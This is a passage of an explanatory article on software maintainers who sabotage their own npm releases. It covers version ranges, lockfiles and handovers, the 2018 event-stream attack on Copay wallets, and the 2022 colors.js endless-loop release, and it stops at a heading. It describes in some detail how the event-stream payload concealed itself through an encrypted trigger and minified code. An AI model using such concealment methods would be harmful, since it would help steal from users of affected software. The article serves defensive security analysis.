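# Maintainers who sabotage their own software releases

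## How a package release reaches users and who controls it

A sabotage release is a version of a software package that someone with the right to publish it has deliberately made harmful. The publisher is the project's maintainer or someone the maintainer gave or sold it to, so no break-in is involved. The harmful version reaches users the same way as an ordinary bug fix. In 2018 the new maintainer of event-stream, a small JavaScript package, used it to target cryptocurrency wallets. In January 2022 the maintainer of colors.js released a version that printed garbage text in an endless loop, and two months later the maintainer of node-ipc released one that overwrote files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. More cases followed in 2025 and 2026, some in projects the publisher had bought.

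These releases worked because programmers rarely write a whole application from scratch. For common jobs, such as colouring text on a screen or reading a date, they use ready-made code from packages. A package is a bundle of code with a settings file that gives its name, its version number and the other packages it needs. People publish and download packages through a public service called a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. npm holds more than three million packages and belongs to GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. (The program that fetches packages from the registry to a developer's computer is also called npm.) A maintainer looks after a package and can publish new versions of it, often as a volunteer with no contract with anyone who uses the code.

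A program's dependencies are the packages it needs. Most of these packages have dependencies of their own, which are called the program's transitive dependencies.

### From the maintainer's computer to someone else's application

Suppose a company's web application uses a framework, the framework uses a build tool, and the build tool uses a small package for splitting text, currently at version 3.3.5. The company's developers chose the framework, but they may never have heard of the text-splitting package or its maintainer.

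The maintainer changes some code, raises the version number to 3.3.6 and runs npm's publish command. The program packs the files into an archive and uploads it under the maintainer's account, and the registry checks that the account is allowed to publish the package. For most of npm's history, the new version became available immediately. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now scans a new version for malicious code first, which typically takes about five minutes, and then publishes it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an extra step that projects can choose, in which the version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone.

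The company's own computers fetch version 3.3.6 because the build tool's settings file lists the text splitter with a version range, "^3.3.5", instead of the exact version 3.3.5. The range automatically accepts future versions.

Version numbers on npm have three parts. npm's documentation recommends that maintainers raise the third number for bug fixes, the second for new features that leave old uses working, and the first for changes that may break other people's programs. The caret in "^3.3.5" relies on that convention. The range covers any version from 3.3.5 up to, but not including, 4.0.0, according to the rules in *Versions of dependencies*, part of the manual for Yarn, another program that downloads from the same registry. Versions 3.3.6, 3.4.0 and 3.99.0 would all qualify. When a machine next installs the application from scratch, npm works down the chain from framework to build tool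 to text splitter and looks for the newest version that fits. It installs 3.3.6 without anyone at the company or on the build tool's team having decided to take it.

Version ranges deliver security fixes to people who would never install them by hand. They are also the default. Yarn writes a caret range whenever a developer adds a package, and NodeSource's *Semver tilde and caret* records that npm has done the same since February 2014. But the version-numbering convention is only a recommendation, and the maintainer picks the number, so a maintainer who wants a harmful release to spread can label it a bug fix. Even the more cautious tilde range "~3.3.5", which accepts only bug fixes, would let in 3.3.6, which was the harmful version of event-stream.

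Once a package is on a machine, its code can run during installation and again when the application starts and loads its dependencies. Until version 12, whose release The Hacker News (2026) reported in July, npm by default ran any setup scripts a dependency contained without asking. The new default does not affect code that runs when the application starts, so malicious code in the ordinary body of a package still gets through, as heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* points out. JavaScript on a server normally gives a dependency the same access to files and the network as the application that loads it, so even a package that only splits text can read whatever the company's application can read. If the company ships the application to customers, they receive the package's code too.

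### What a lockfile changes

The company could write exact version numbers in its own settings file. That would fix the version of the framework but not of the text splitter, which the file doesn't list. npm's manual illustrates this problem with three packages, where A depends on B and B depends on C. If different people write A and B, A's author has no way to refuse new versions of C while B stays the same.

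A lockfile solves this for the application. When npm first works out which versions fit, it lists every package in the tree in a file named package-lock.json. Each entry records the package's exact version, the address it came from, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the package. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, later installs reproduce the same tree, whatever maintainers have published since. Fixing a dependency to one exact version is called pinning. If the company made its lockfile while 3.3.5 was the newest version, its servers keep installing 3.3.5 after 3.3.6 appears.

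A lockfile protects a team only until someone updates the dependencies or deletes the file. A lockfile created the day after a harmful release will pin the harmful version, and the hash check won't catch the problem because the downloaded file matches the one the maintainer published.

Users do not get a package's lockfile, either. npm leaves package-lock.json out of published packages and ignores any copy outside the project where the developer runs the install. So the build tool's maintainers can pin 3.3.5 for their own work while their users receive 3.3.6. npm offers a variant that maintainers can publish, but advises against using it except for command-line tools and similar finished programs.

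Some download programs now have a cooldown, a rule that blocks any version released less than a set number of days ago. The blogger Robert found from the registry's timestamps and settings that pnpm, a rival to npm's own program, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm's cooldown is off unless a developer turns it on.

### Release authority

Control over a package's releases depends on release authority, the permission to publish a version that users will receive as genuine. On npm, every account on a package's list of owners has this authority. According to a page of npm's manual last edited in 2023, there is only one level of access, so anyone added to the list can publish new versions, edit the package's details and add further owners. An owner therefore cannot let a helper fix the description without also letting that helper publish code to every program whose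 version range accepts the new release.

Release authority can also pass to someone else by gift or sale, which is called a handover. npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account* describes a short procedure. The owner enters the newcomer's username and sends an invitation, the newcomer accepts, and the old owner removes his or her own name from the list of maintainers. npm asks the owner to choose a "trusted" user, but the procedure has no step for checking the newcomer or informing the people whose programs depend on the package. Their version ranges stay the same, so users who trusted one person now depend on another, usually without knowing it. The exception is a package whose name includes its owner's account name. npm does not allow such a package to be transferred, so a successor has to publish under a new name and users have to choose to switch to it.

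Control of the published package is separate from control of the public source code. The registry distributes whatever archive the publisher uploaded, though many people read a project's source on GitHub and assume the registry distributes the same code. *The event-stream vulnerability*, by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, notes that npm had no rule in 2018 requiring the two to match. The event-stream attacker exploited this.

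### Four kinds of bad release

Two questions sort harmful releases: was the publisher entitled to publish, and did the publisher intend harm?

| Situation | Entitled to publish? | Intended harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage release by the owner | Yes | Yes | colors.js, 2022 |
| Sabotage release after a handover | Yes | Yes | event-stream, 2018 |
| Account takeover | No | Yes | ua-parser-js, 2021 |
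| Honest mistake | Yes | No | A bug fix that breaks other programs |

In an account takeover, an attacker publishes a release through a maintainer's stolen account, as happened with ua-parser-js, a package that identifies web browsers. In sabotage by an owner and sabotage after a handover, the publisher has the authority to release the package, but the two cases differ in how the publisher got it. This difference matters in practice because people can check who a new maintainer is at the time of a handover. They have no similar occasion for a check when an author sabotages his own package after ten years of good work.

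Records usually show whether the person who published a release was entitled to do so, but outsiders have to infer intent from the payload, which is the harmful part of the release, and the trigger, which is the condition that makes it run. An endless loop might be a mistake, but code that checks a computer's country before deleting files is deliberate, and so is code that its author has encrypted. Sometimes the maintainer announces the motive. If no one does, even entitlement can remain in doubt, because the registry's public entry looks the same whether a thief used the maintainer's account or the maintainer falsely claims that one did.

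A break-in at a vendor's build system, such as the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, is not maintainer sabotage, because the intruders alter the product without the publisher's knowledge. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 resembles the handover cases. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the file-compression tool's maintainer, gained the authority to publish releases, and then published versions with a hidden way into users' machines.

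Existing catalogues group these cases differently. CNCF's *Types of Supply Chain Compromise* uses one class, "Malicious Maintainer", for long-standing maintainers who go rogue, newcomers who attack soon after gaining responsibility, and thieves who use a maintainer's account. That grouping makes sense for users deciding which releases to distrust. It is much less useful for choosing a defence, because a stronger login keeps out thieves but doesn't stop maintainers from misusing their own accounts.

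### Why a valid login or signature does not help

A login shows that whoever is publishing has the maintainer's password and second factor. A maintainer who sabotages their own release has both, so they pass every check of this sort. Staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it, has the same limit because the saboteur can give that approval, though it can stop a thief who has stolen an automated publishing key but not the maintainer's phone.

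Digital signatures can verify more about a release's origin than logins can. Both npm and PyPI support attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. An attestation might establish that a particular build service produced version 3.3.6 from a particular public repository and that nobody has altered the file since. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* states that a valid signature proves that the signer had access to an identity when the package was built, but not that anyone should trust that identity. npm's *Generating provenance statements* also warns that a package with established provenance may still contain malicious code.

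PyPI notes that attestations let users see when a project's releases start to come from a different source, which may be a sign that control has changed hands. This would expose a newcomer who moves the project to a new repository, but not one who takes over the old repository along with the package. Attestations can also reveal a published archive that does not match the public source, and SLSA's *Supply chain threats* argues that such a check would have blocked the route used in the event-stream case. But an owner who puts harmful code in the public source still gets an accurate attestation for it.

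SLSA is a widely used specification for protecting software on its way to users. Its *Threats & mitigations* page covers the case of a producer with a good reputation who suddenly decides to harm consumers, and states that SLSA's controls cannot directly prevent it. Users need some other basis for trust, such as a large and active body of users who might spot bad code, or an organisation with a legal position and a reputation to lose. A small package that one volunteer publishes and few people read has neither. Version 1.2 of the specification, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), also covers how projects write and review source code. Only projects with more than one person can use review to put someone else between a maintainer and a release.

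### What the evidence can show

Most of what is known about sabotage releases comes from case reports, in which maintainers, affected users, security companies and journalists describe what one release contained and how it spread. The harmful code usually survives, so independent readers can check what it did and when it would run, which makes these reports good evidence of how the sabotage worked. They are poor evidence of how often sabotage happens, because someone has to notice the harm and think it worth writing up, and a payload with a narrow enough trigger may never be discovered. Incident reports from companies, including AI developers, are also limited by what the company chooses to disclose.

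Collections of cases do not solve this problem. CNCF's *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* states that it aims to give examples of many kinds of attack rather than list every one. Its table labels eight of nearly a hundred entries "Malicious Maintainer", but at least two of the eight, ua-parser-js and the joint entry for coa and rc, were account takeovers. SLSA files event-stream under dependency threats instead. A percentage calculated from either list would reflect how its compilers chose and labelled cases more than how maintainers behave.

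Measurements of a whole registry give a better picture of scale. Researchers can count how many packages depend on a given maintainer, or how many malicious versions a registry has removed, though removal records seldom show whether a version was published by the owner or by someone who had stolen the owner's access. Download counts do not show how many users were harmed, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and not every download causes harm. Studies of online discussion show how developers argued about a sabotage release, but they cover only developers who chose to post. Retrospective tests assess whether a defence, such as a seven-day cooldown, would have stopped the releases already on record. They can rule out a defence that would have failed in those cases, but they cannot show how a maintainer who knew about the cooldown would have acted. Such a maintainer could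 set the sabotage to trigger on the eighth day.

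## The event-stream handover of 2018

Dominic Tarr first published event-stream in 2011. The package helps JavaScript programs handle streams, meaning data that arrives piece by piece, such as a long file read one line at a time. Tarr soon lost interest in it. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, a podcast interview from shortly after the attack became public, he said he wrote a better basis for such code after about eleven months and later replaced that too. Gulp, a tool for building web projects, then used event-stream in its examples, so the package became popular after Tarr had moved on.

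By 2018 Tarr had 422 packages on npm. He had made no feature changes to event-stream in five years, neither he nor his friends used it, and he mostly ignored the support requests he still received. Yet 3,931 other packages depended on it, according to Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), written for the security company Snyk. People and automated systems were downloading it about two million times a week.

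### From the offer of help to the malicious release

In July 2015 a user asked on event-stream's GitHub page whether the project would welcome a "flatmap" function, a common tool for processing lists and streams. Tarr replied that he would accept a contribution. Grander and Tal speculate that the attacker later found this exchange and planned the attack around it. On 5 August 2018 someone using the name Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream. Between then and 4 September, a GitHub user called right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said that event-stream had been useful, and offered to spend a few hours a week maintaining it. Tarr told Changelog that nobody had ever offered before and that he gladly accepted.

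Tarr gave right9ctrl full publishing rights on npm. *STAMPing on event-stream*, an analysis by the software consultant Hillel Wayne, reports that he also tried to transfer the GitHub project. GitHub's rules blocked this because right9ctrl already had a copy of the project, so Tarr made right9ctrl an administrator of the existing page. The project therefore stayed at its old address, under the name of Tarr, a well-known author who no longer ran it.

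The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with routine, useful work on 4 and 5 September, updating some dependencies, adding examples and releasing version 3.3.5. On 9 September right9ctrl added flatmap-stream as a dependency and released version 3.3.6.

Version 3.3.6, usually named as the harmful one, did no harm for its first 26 days. Its settings file listed the dependency flatmap-stream as "^0.1.0", a range that also allowed 0.1.1, which did not exist yet. A reviewer who read every line of 3.3.6 and its new dependency on release day would have found nothing malicious.

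On 16 September right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream again and released version 4.0.0. This helped the attack, because developers who checked the newest version saw clean code, while programs with a range that stopped short of 4.0.0 stayed on 3.3.6. Wayne points out that developers who used event-stream directly would probably move to 4.0.0 themselves, but those who received it through another package might never have heard of it and were likely to stay on 3.3.6.

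Meanwhile, Tarr was getting rid of old projects in bulk. Strangers kept asking him for help with code he no longer cared about, and turning them away upset him. He disowned about 340 packages, most of them by moving them to a new npm account whose password he deliberately forgot. If a package already had another publisher, he removed himself as a publisher instead. He did this with event-stream a few weeks after the handover because right9ctrl seemed to be looking after it.

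Version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream, released on 5 October, contained the malicious code. After that, a fresh installation of event-stream 3.3.6 could fetch it automatically, without any new release of event-stream. The attacker had put the code in the package's minified file, a compressed copy with the comments and spacing removed and the names shortened. Programmers often ship minified files to make web pages load faster, and they rarely read them. The copy on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, as Wayne acknowledged in a correction after first writing that it did.

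### How the payload found its target

The attack targeted users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by the payments company BitPay. Copay's developers used event-stream indirectly, through a package called npm-run-all, which depended on ps-tree, which depended on event-stream. The ps-tree settings specified event-stream "~3.3.0", a range that included 3.3.6 but not the clean 4.0.0.

Wayne traces the infection to 25 September, when Copay's developers accidentally updated all their dependencies while trying to update one, and says they released a new version on 1 October. Those dates can't fully explain the infection, because the malicious version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1, came out on 5 October. The September update could have brought in event-stream 3.3.6 with the harmless flatmap-stream 0.1.0, but a later installation must have fetched 0.1.1.

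*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the EuroSec security workshop, divides the payload into a bootstrapper, an injector and a harvester.

The bootstrapper was the only part that could run in every affected program. A JavaScript project's settings file can include a one-line description, which npm makes available to code running in the project. The bootstrapper tried this description as a key to encrypted text that the attacker had stored in a file disguised as test data. In almost every program the key was wrong, so decryption failed, the code suppressed the error, and the package worked normally. Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", was the correct key, and the bootstrapper used it to decrypt the injector.

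This trigger concealed the target as well as the payload. Anyone who reads code that checks whether a computer is in a certain country can see which country it is, but a reader of flatmap-stream could find the encrypted text without learning what it did or whom it was for. A GitHub user called maths22 eventually decrypted the text by trying the descriptions of npm packages as keys, one after another.

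The injector ran on the computers of Copay's developers, but only when they built a release for Android, iOS or desktop computers. It wrote the harvester into a file belonging to ZXing, a harmless barcode library that Copay used, and reset the file's timestamps to hide the change. When the build ended, it restored the original text, so the finished app contained the harvester but the developers' folder looked much as it had before. Arvanitis and colleagues note that whoever wrote this knew Copay's build scripts well.

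The harvester ran on the phones and computers of Copay's users. It checked that the wallet was connected to the real Bitcoin network and looked up the balance. If the account held more than 100 bitcoins or 1,000 units of Bitcoin Cash, a related currency, the harvester marked it. It also replaced the app's routine for fetching private keys, the secret codes needed to spend the coins. The new routine returned the keys as usual, so the wallet kept working, but for a marked account it also sent a copy to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

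The published analyses disagree about what the harvester took from accounts with smaller balances. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) describes the balance threshold as a condition for taking either account details or private keys. Arvanitis and colleagues agree with npm in their overview, but in their detailed analysis a few pages later they state that the harvester sent account credentials whatever the balance and applied the threshold only to private keys. The detailed analysis is probably the better guide because it follows the code step by step. If it is right, the attacker could have collected information about many ordinary users without getting the keys needed to spend their money.

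### Discovery and removal

The attacker made a mistake in the bootstrapper by decrypting the text with a function that Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had marked as outdated. The function could trigger a warning on the developer's screen. The bootstrapper tried the key before it could determine whether it was inside Copay, so the warning could appear in programs the attacker was not targeting.

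On 29 October a developer named Jayden Seric reported an unexpected warning from nodemon, a programming tool that also depended on event-stream. Over the next three weeks nobody publicly identified the cause. Another user reported the matter to both projects on 19 November, and the next day Ayrton Sparling, who used the name FallingSnow, recognised a probable attack and opened a public issue on event-stream's GitHub page. (The abstract of the EuroSec paper dates this report to 5 October, which is actually the date of the malicious release.)

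Grander and Tal think the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning. The discovery began when a developer, annoyed by the warning, asked about it. No routine security check had caught the package in the previous 24 days. Copay's own developers could easily have missed the warning because their app used Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Wayne explains that the warning would have appeared in a part of Electron that developers have to take special steps to monitor.

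Tarr could not withdraw the malicious version because he had removed his own access. He told Changelog that he would otherwise have unpublished it as soon as someone reported it, and that the story might never have reached the news.

npm says its security team learned of the package on the morning of 26 November. Wayne found that people had told npm's support staff by 22 November at the latest, and probably on 20 November. He attributes the delay partly to the Thanksgiving holiday and partly to confusing instructions on where to report a malicious package. On 26 November npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 from the registry and took control of the event-stream package. The malicious version of flatmap-stream had been available for 52 days, including six days after Sparling's public warning.

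A Copay official mistakenly wrote on GitHub that the company had never released the malicious code to users, as Ars Technica reported, and then corrected the statement. Versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 had contained the code. BitPay told users to assume that their private keys were no longer secret, install version 5.2.0, create a new wallet and send their money there. Restoring the old wallet from its twelve-word backup phrase would not help, because the phrase would recreate the same keys. The separate BitPay wallet app had also included the code but was not vulnerable to it.

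### Eight million downloads and no documented theft

Grander and Tal put the number of downloads at 8 million. The Hacker News (2018) reported this as nearly 8 million "application programmers" who had downloaded the code. CNCF roughly estimates more than 12 million downloads, which is about eight weeks' worth at 1.5 million a week.

The payload stayed locked in every program that did not have Copay's description. Millions of copies tried the wrong key and did nothing more, so none of these figures is a count of victims.

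The download count also leaves out the people the attacker wanted to rob, Copay's users, who installed a finished app rather than downloading event-stream from npm. One download on a Copay developer's computer, followed by a release build, could put the harvester on every phone that received the new version. A better measure of the danger would be how many people opened versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 and how many of them held more than 100 bitcoins. BitPay gives neither number in its account of the security changes it made afterwards.

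There is little evidence about actual losses. In its first announcement, quoted in SC Magazine's *Hacker takes over JavaScript library, injects malware to steal Bitcoin*, BitPay said it was still investigating whether anyone had used the code against Copay users. On 27 November The Next Web's *PSA* (2018) described the extent of any exploitation as unclear. BitPay's later account describes the attacker's aim but mentions no theft. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack succeeded and directly affected "several users", but they do not identify the users or cite any evidence of stolen money.

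Tarr, by contrast, told Changelog that the attack had failed completely. He seems to have thought so partly because he believed the wallet hadn't been fully released, which Copay's correction contradicts. The safest conclusion is that the harvester reached the public and that no one has documented a theft. Thefts may still have occurred, because a payment made with a stolen private key looks like any other on the Bitcoin network, and a victim might never connect the loss with a programming package.

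The attacker also used only a small part of the access the handover provided. Grander and Tal note that the same code, running in millions of places, could have done many other kinds of damage. Companies with no connection to Bitcoin escaped because right9ctrl was not targeting them.

### Tarr's defence and his critics

Tarr first explained on GitHub that the stranger "said he wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him". eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* repeated this remark and his comment that he got nothing from maintaining the module. Many developers were furious. On 26 November, Tarr posted a longer defence, *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018).

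He explained that he had written event-stream for fun and to learn, and had given it away because sharing was easy and helped other people learn. Once the fun stopped, he said, a popular package brought its maintainer nothing but work. He had once been promoted from dishwasher to cook at a restaurant, for an extra 50 cents an hour and far more responsibility. He compared that to maintaining a popular package, which came with a much larger responsibility and no raise.

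He also argued that he had followed normal practice. JavaScript programmers had shared publishing rights with contributors since the early days of npm, and he had done it before without trouble. In his view, the custom worked well until Bitcoin became popular and gave thieves a reason to abuse it. At the time, right9ctrl looked like someone trying to help.

Tarr's broader complaint was that a maintainer keeps the responsibility for a package but gets none of the usual benefits of ownership, such as the right to sell or rent it. (Attackers have since bought software projects in order to harm their users, so selling a package can also put its users at risk.) He proposed either that companies pay maintainers and rely only on packages that someone is definitely maintaining, or that people help maintain the packages they depend on. He preferred shared maintenance. He told Changelog that he liked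 programming as a hobby, and that responsibility should fall on the people who would suffer if the code went wrong.

Tarr's critics did not accept that an unpaid author owes users nothing. One commenter beneath his statement accepted that his software licence might deal with his legal position, but argued that people sometimes have social and civic responsibilities they never asked for. Others asked why he had not stopped maintaining the package or marked it as abandoned. The security company Sophos instead criticised users, asking why so many developers had "immediately and blindly trusted the new maintainer" (quoted in Slashdot's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Reveals Open Source 'Developer Infrastructure' Exploit*).

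Sophos's question assumes that developers knew there was a new maintainer, but a handover on npm gave them no notice.

This is also the weak point in Tarr's defence. He was free to stop working, and anyone could already continue his work by copying the code and publishing it under another name. But copying the code would not have given right9ctrl event-stream's existing users. Only Tarr could hand over the power to send them new code, and he gave it to a stranger based on an email. Checking who receives that power is a much smaller duty than maintaining a package forever, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone paid him.

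In the Changelog interview, the hosts described a suggestion that maintainers who leave should let others start separate copies, which would have to earn their own reputations. Tarr agreed that, in hindsight, the answer was something like that. He had been moving towards the same decision for his other packages, and he might have refused to hand over event-stream if right9ctrl had written a month later. But he also pointed out that if event-stream were announced as abandoned, an attacker could publish a copy, answer questions politely and invite worried users to switch.

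That attack is possible, but it would have been harder to use against Copay than the handover, which required a decision from only one person. Each developer would have had to choose the new package, and the maintainers of ps-tree would have had to change their settings before the code could reach a wallet further down the chain.

### Wayne's case against a single root cause

Wayne approached the dispute as a problem in safety engineering, using STAMP, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's method for studying accidents in complex systems. An investigator using STAMP first lists what the system was supposed to prevent, such as malicious code reaching users, then finds the controls that should have prevented it and works out why they were inadequate. The investigator then asks the same question about the conditions behind those controls, such as what made reading the code impractical if nobody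 read it.

Wayne describes an online argument in which most people picked one culprit. Some blamed Tarr for giving the package away. Others said that Tarr had promised nothing and blamed Copay for shipping code it had not checked. Still others blamed npm, which distributed a minified file without verifying that it matched the readable source. Wayne thinks that the fix suggested by each explanation would leave similar attacks possible.

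He argues against the demand for more careful maintainers, writing that "you cannot fix things with discipline". Copay had about 2,700 dependencies, and he roughly estimates that 1,700 people managed them. Safety would require all of them to avoid mistakes indefinitely. Even perfect care during handovers would not stop an attacker from stealing a maintainer's account, or from publishing a useful package and turning it malicious later.

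The complaint against Copay has a similar problem. Its developers could have read every line of npm-run-all, ps-tree and event-stream without finding the malicious code, which was one level further down. Nobody in the chain clearly had the job of checking all of it. The maintainers of ps-tree last updated it in March and may not have known that event-stream 3.3.6 existed. Wayne also doubts that people can stay alert through hundreds of harmless updates. A rule to inspect only packages with new owners would help for a while, but right9ctrl made several good changes before the bad one, and a patient attacker could make more.

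Refusing updates would not have been a simple answer for Copay either, because it would also have missed security fixes. Wayne treats this as a conflict in the system's design and admits he has no solution.

npm would have had difficulty checking minified files because programmers make them with different tools, which may not always produce identical results. Wayne asks why Copay needed minified code at all. Small files make sense for a web page, which a browser has to download before showing it, but Copay's users downloaded the whole app in advance and gained little from a smaller file. The developers had kept the habit of minifying code from web programming, and this gave the attacker a place to hide malicious code.

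Wayne ends by listing fifteen properties that made the attack possible, including the large number of tiny packages with one or two maintainers, the lack of any way to limit what a package can do, and the difficulty of finding out who maintains a program's dependencies. He argues that fixing one supposed root cause would not make the system safe, even though it is easy and attractive.

The analysis has limits, some of which Wayne states himself. He had no inside knowledge of npm or Copay and was new to the JavaScript world. His list also doesn't rank the fifteen properties, though they were not equally important. Without the handover, right9ctrl would have needed another way into Copay, but could have done without minified files by putting the same code in an ordinary file that few people would have opened. Arvanitis and colleagues, who considered a range of technical defences, doubted that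 the usual program-analysis tools would have caught the malicious code.

Wayne and the people who criticized Tarr were partly answering different questions. Wayne wanted to know how to prevent the next attack, and it makes little sense to do that by relying on thousands of volunteers never to misjudge a stranger. Many of the critics wanted to know whether Tarr had behaved badly. Wayne's argument weakens the case that Tarr was the whole explanation, but Tarr could still have been careless even if the system was dangerously designed.

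One property on Wayne's list, heavy dependence on old and often obsolete packages, still applies to event-stream. Its latest release is 4.0.1. In September 2026 the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms showed about 25 million downloads in a month for the packages associated with event-stream's repository.

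## colors.js and faker.js, January 2022

Tarr gave event-stream away before anyone misused it. In each of the two best-known breakdowns on npm, in March 2016 and January 2022, the author still controlled the packages and caused the breakdown.

### left-pad and the rules on removal

In 2016 Azer Koçulu, a programmer in Oakland, California, had 273 packages on npm. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines long and added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Another was called kik, and the company behind the messaging app Kik wanted the name. When the two sides could not agree, npm gave the name to the company, on the grounds that most people who typed "kik" would expect the company's code. On 22 March Koçulu withdrew kik and his 272 other packages from the registry without warning.

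Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, many of them through other packages. Shortly after 2:30 that afternoon, Pacific time, installations began failing at a rate of hundreds a minute. Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published a copy that worked identically. npm's rules let him reuse the abandoned name but not the old version numbers, so he called it 1.0.0. Babel, a popular tool for converting JavaScript code, relied on a package pinned to version 0.0.3, which was no longer available, so its installations kept failing. npm restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup at 4:55 and said the disruption had lasted two and a half hours. It did not need Koçulu's consent, because his open-source licence allowed anyone to republish the code.

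A week later, on 29 March according to ADTmag (2016), npm made old versions much harder to withdraw. Maintainers could remove a version freely only in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if it would break other people's installations. npm (2020) later let maintainers remove some older packages themselves. Under npm's current policy, they can remove one only if no other package on the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner.

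None of these rules limits what a maintainer may put in the next version. By 2022 a maintainer could no longer delete a popular package, but could still publish a newer version that was empty or broken.

### Squires's complaint about unpaid work

Marak Squires created colors.js, which colours text in a command-line window, and faker.js, which invents realistic names, addresses and other data for software tests. In November 2020 he opened an issue on faker.js's GitHub page titled "No more free work from Marak – Pay Me or Fork This". To fork a project is to copy its code and develop the copy separately. BleepingComputer's *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* quotes him as telling companies to send him "a six figure yearly contract" or have someone else take on the work. Two weeks before opening the issue, he had written on Twitter that he had lost his belongings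 in an apartment fire and was barely avoiding homelessness, according to I Like Kill Nerds' *Marak Takes An Open Source Stand* (2020).

Squires set out the grievance at length the following April in *monetizing open source is problematic* (Marak, 2021). He wrote that most Fortune 500 companies used faker in some way, but most of the donations came from fellow developers. To fund the work, he spent about a month building Faker Cloud, a website that supplied test data for a monthly fee. Two engineers from Retool, a software company with $75 million in funding, signed up and tried all its features. Retool was already giving faker $500 a month. A few weeks later, it launched a free service that did the same job, with sample portraits loaded from Squires's own server. Squires accepted that Retool could legally copy him. He emailed its chief executive, offering to sell both faker and Faker Cloud,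 and got a quick, friendly reply but heard nothing more.

This is only Squires's account. The Register's *JavaScript dev deliberately screws up own popular npm packages* (2022) reports that the company had not answered a request for comment.

In the same post, Squires explained why faker needed a stable home. He wrote that even a small disruption to an open-source tool could lead to "millions of dollars of damages in lost time". He therefore understood, months before the sabotage, how much it could harm the people who used his code.

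Some early coverage got the order of events wrong. Gizmodo's *An Open-Source Developer Just Caused a Whole Lot of Chaos* says Squires sabotaged the packages and announced afterward that he would no longer work for free, but he had announced this fourteen months before the sabotage. He explained very little in January 2022. When The Register asked him for comment, he replied "brb soup". He had also put a question on faker's front page about what really happened to Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who killed himself in 2013 while facing prosecution for downloading millions of academic articles. Anger about unpaid work is the most plausible motive because it is the only grievance he had spelled out, but this is inferred from posts at least eight months old.

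### From 4 to 9 January

On 4 January Squires wiped faker's code from GitHub, leaving a single change labelled "endgame", and published an empty version, 6.6.6, to npm. The date comes from Faker (2022), the announcement by the team that later revived the project. Ben Josef's Snyk article, *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker* (2022), dates the GitHub change to 5 January.

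Numbering the empty faker release 6.6.6 limited the damage. The last working version was 5.5.3, and a caret range based on it excludes 6.0.0 and later. The empty version could reach people who asked for the newest faker or whose settings accepted any version, but most projects with an ordinary range would have stayed on working code.

On 6 January Squires wrote on Twitter that npm had reverted faker to an earlier version and that GitHub had suspended his access to all his projects. Two days later he was publishing again, perhaps because GitHub had lifted the suspension or because it had never covered his npm account. Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* infers that the suspension was temporary, since his GitHub page was accessible soon afterwards. Squires had just emptied faker but could still release new versions of colors, which had about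 ten times as many downloads.

The package-tracking site VersionEye lists three harmful versions of colors. Version 1.4.44-liberty-2 appeared at 04:24 on 8 January, 1.4.1 at 19:22 the same day, and 1.4.2 on the evening of 9 January. If those times are in Coordinated Universal Time, the first release came out late on 7 January in the United States, which would explain why some reports give that date.

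Version 1.4.1 could spread most easily because ordinary version ranges such as "^1.4.0" accept it automatically. These ranges skip versions with a suffix such as "-liberty-2", which npm treats as prereleases.

Sources disagree about whether colors.js 1.4.2 was safe. OSV's *GSD-2022-1000007* (2022), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities that has since been withdrawn, describes it as the repaired version. GitHub Advisory Database's *Infinite loop causing Denial of Service in colors* (2022) lists it among the harmful versions. GitHub advised going back to 1.4.0, released in September 2019.

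### An endless loop in the main file

Squires described his change to colors as a "new American flag module". It printed "LIBERTY" several times and a flag made of text characters. He also added a loop, which is code that repeats until a condition is met, to the package's main file. The loop counted up from 666 and would stop only at infinity. On every pass it printed "testing" repeatedly in Zalgo text, a style that piles stray marks onto letters until they look corrupted.

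The loop started as soon as a program loaded colors, before the program had used it to colour any text. Node.js normally runs a program's JavaScript one step at a time, so nothing after the loading step could run. A web server would never start answering requests, and a command-line tool would fill the window with gibberish until its user stopped it.

Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which developers use to set up servers and databases by writing code, depended on colors. Developers who ran it saw "LIBERTY LIBERTY LIBERTY" and a stream of strange characters, and the tool never reached the task they wanted done. Amazon's programmers merged a fix on 9 January, titled *fix(jsii): breaks due to faulty version of colors* (otaviomacedo, 2022). Sonatype also lists Jest, Facebook's tool for testing JavaScript, and the Node.js Open CLI Framework among the affected projects.

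This payload was cruder than the one in event-stream. It had no hidden target and stole nothing, and a developer could undo the damage by stopping the program and installing the older version. It was also so conspicuous that users were complaining within hours, whereas the wallet-stealing code in flatmap-stream had gone unrecognised for more than six weeks.

### A supposed bug

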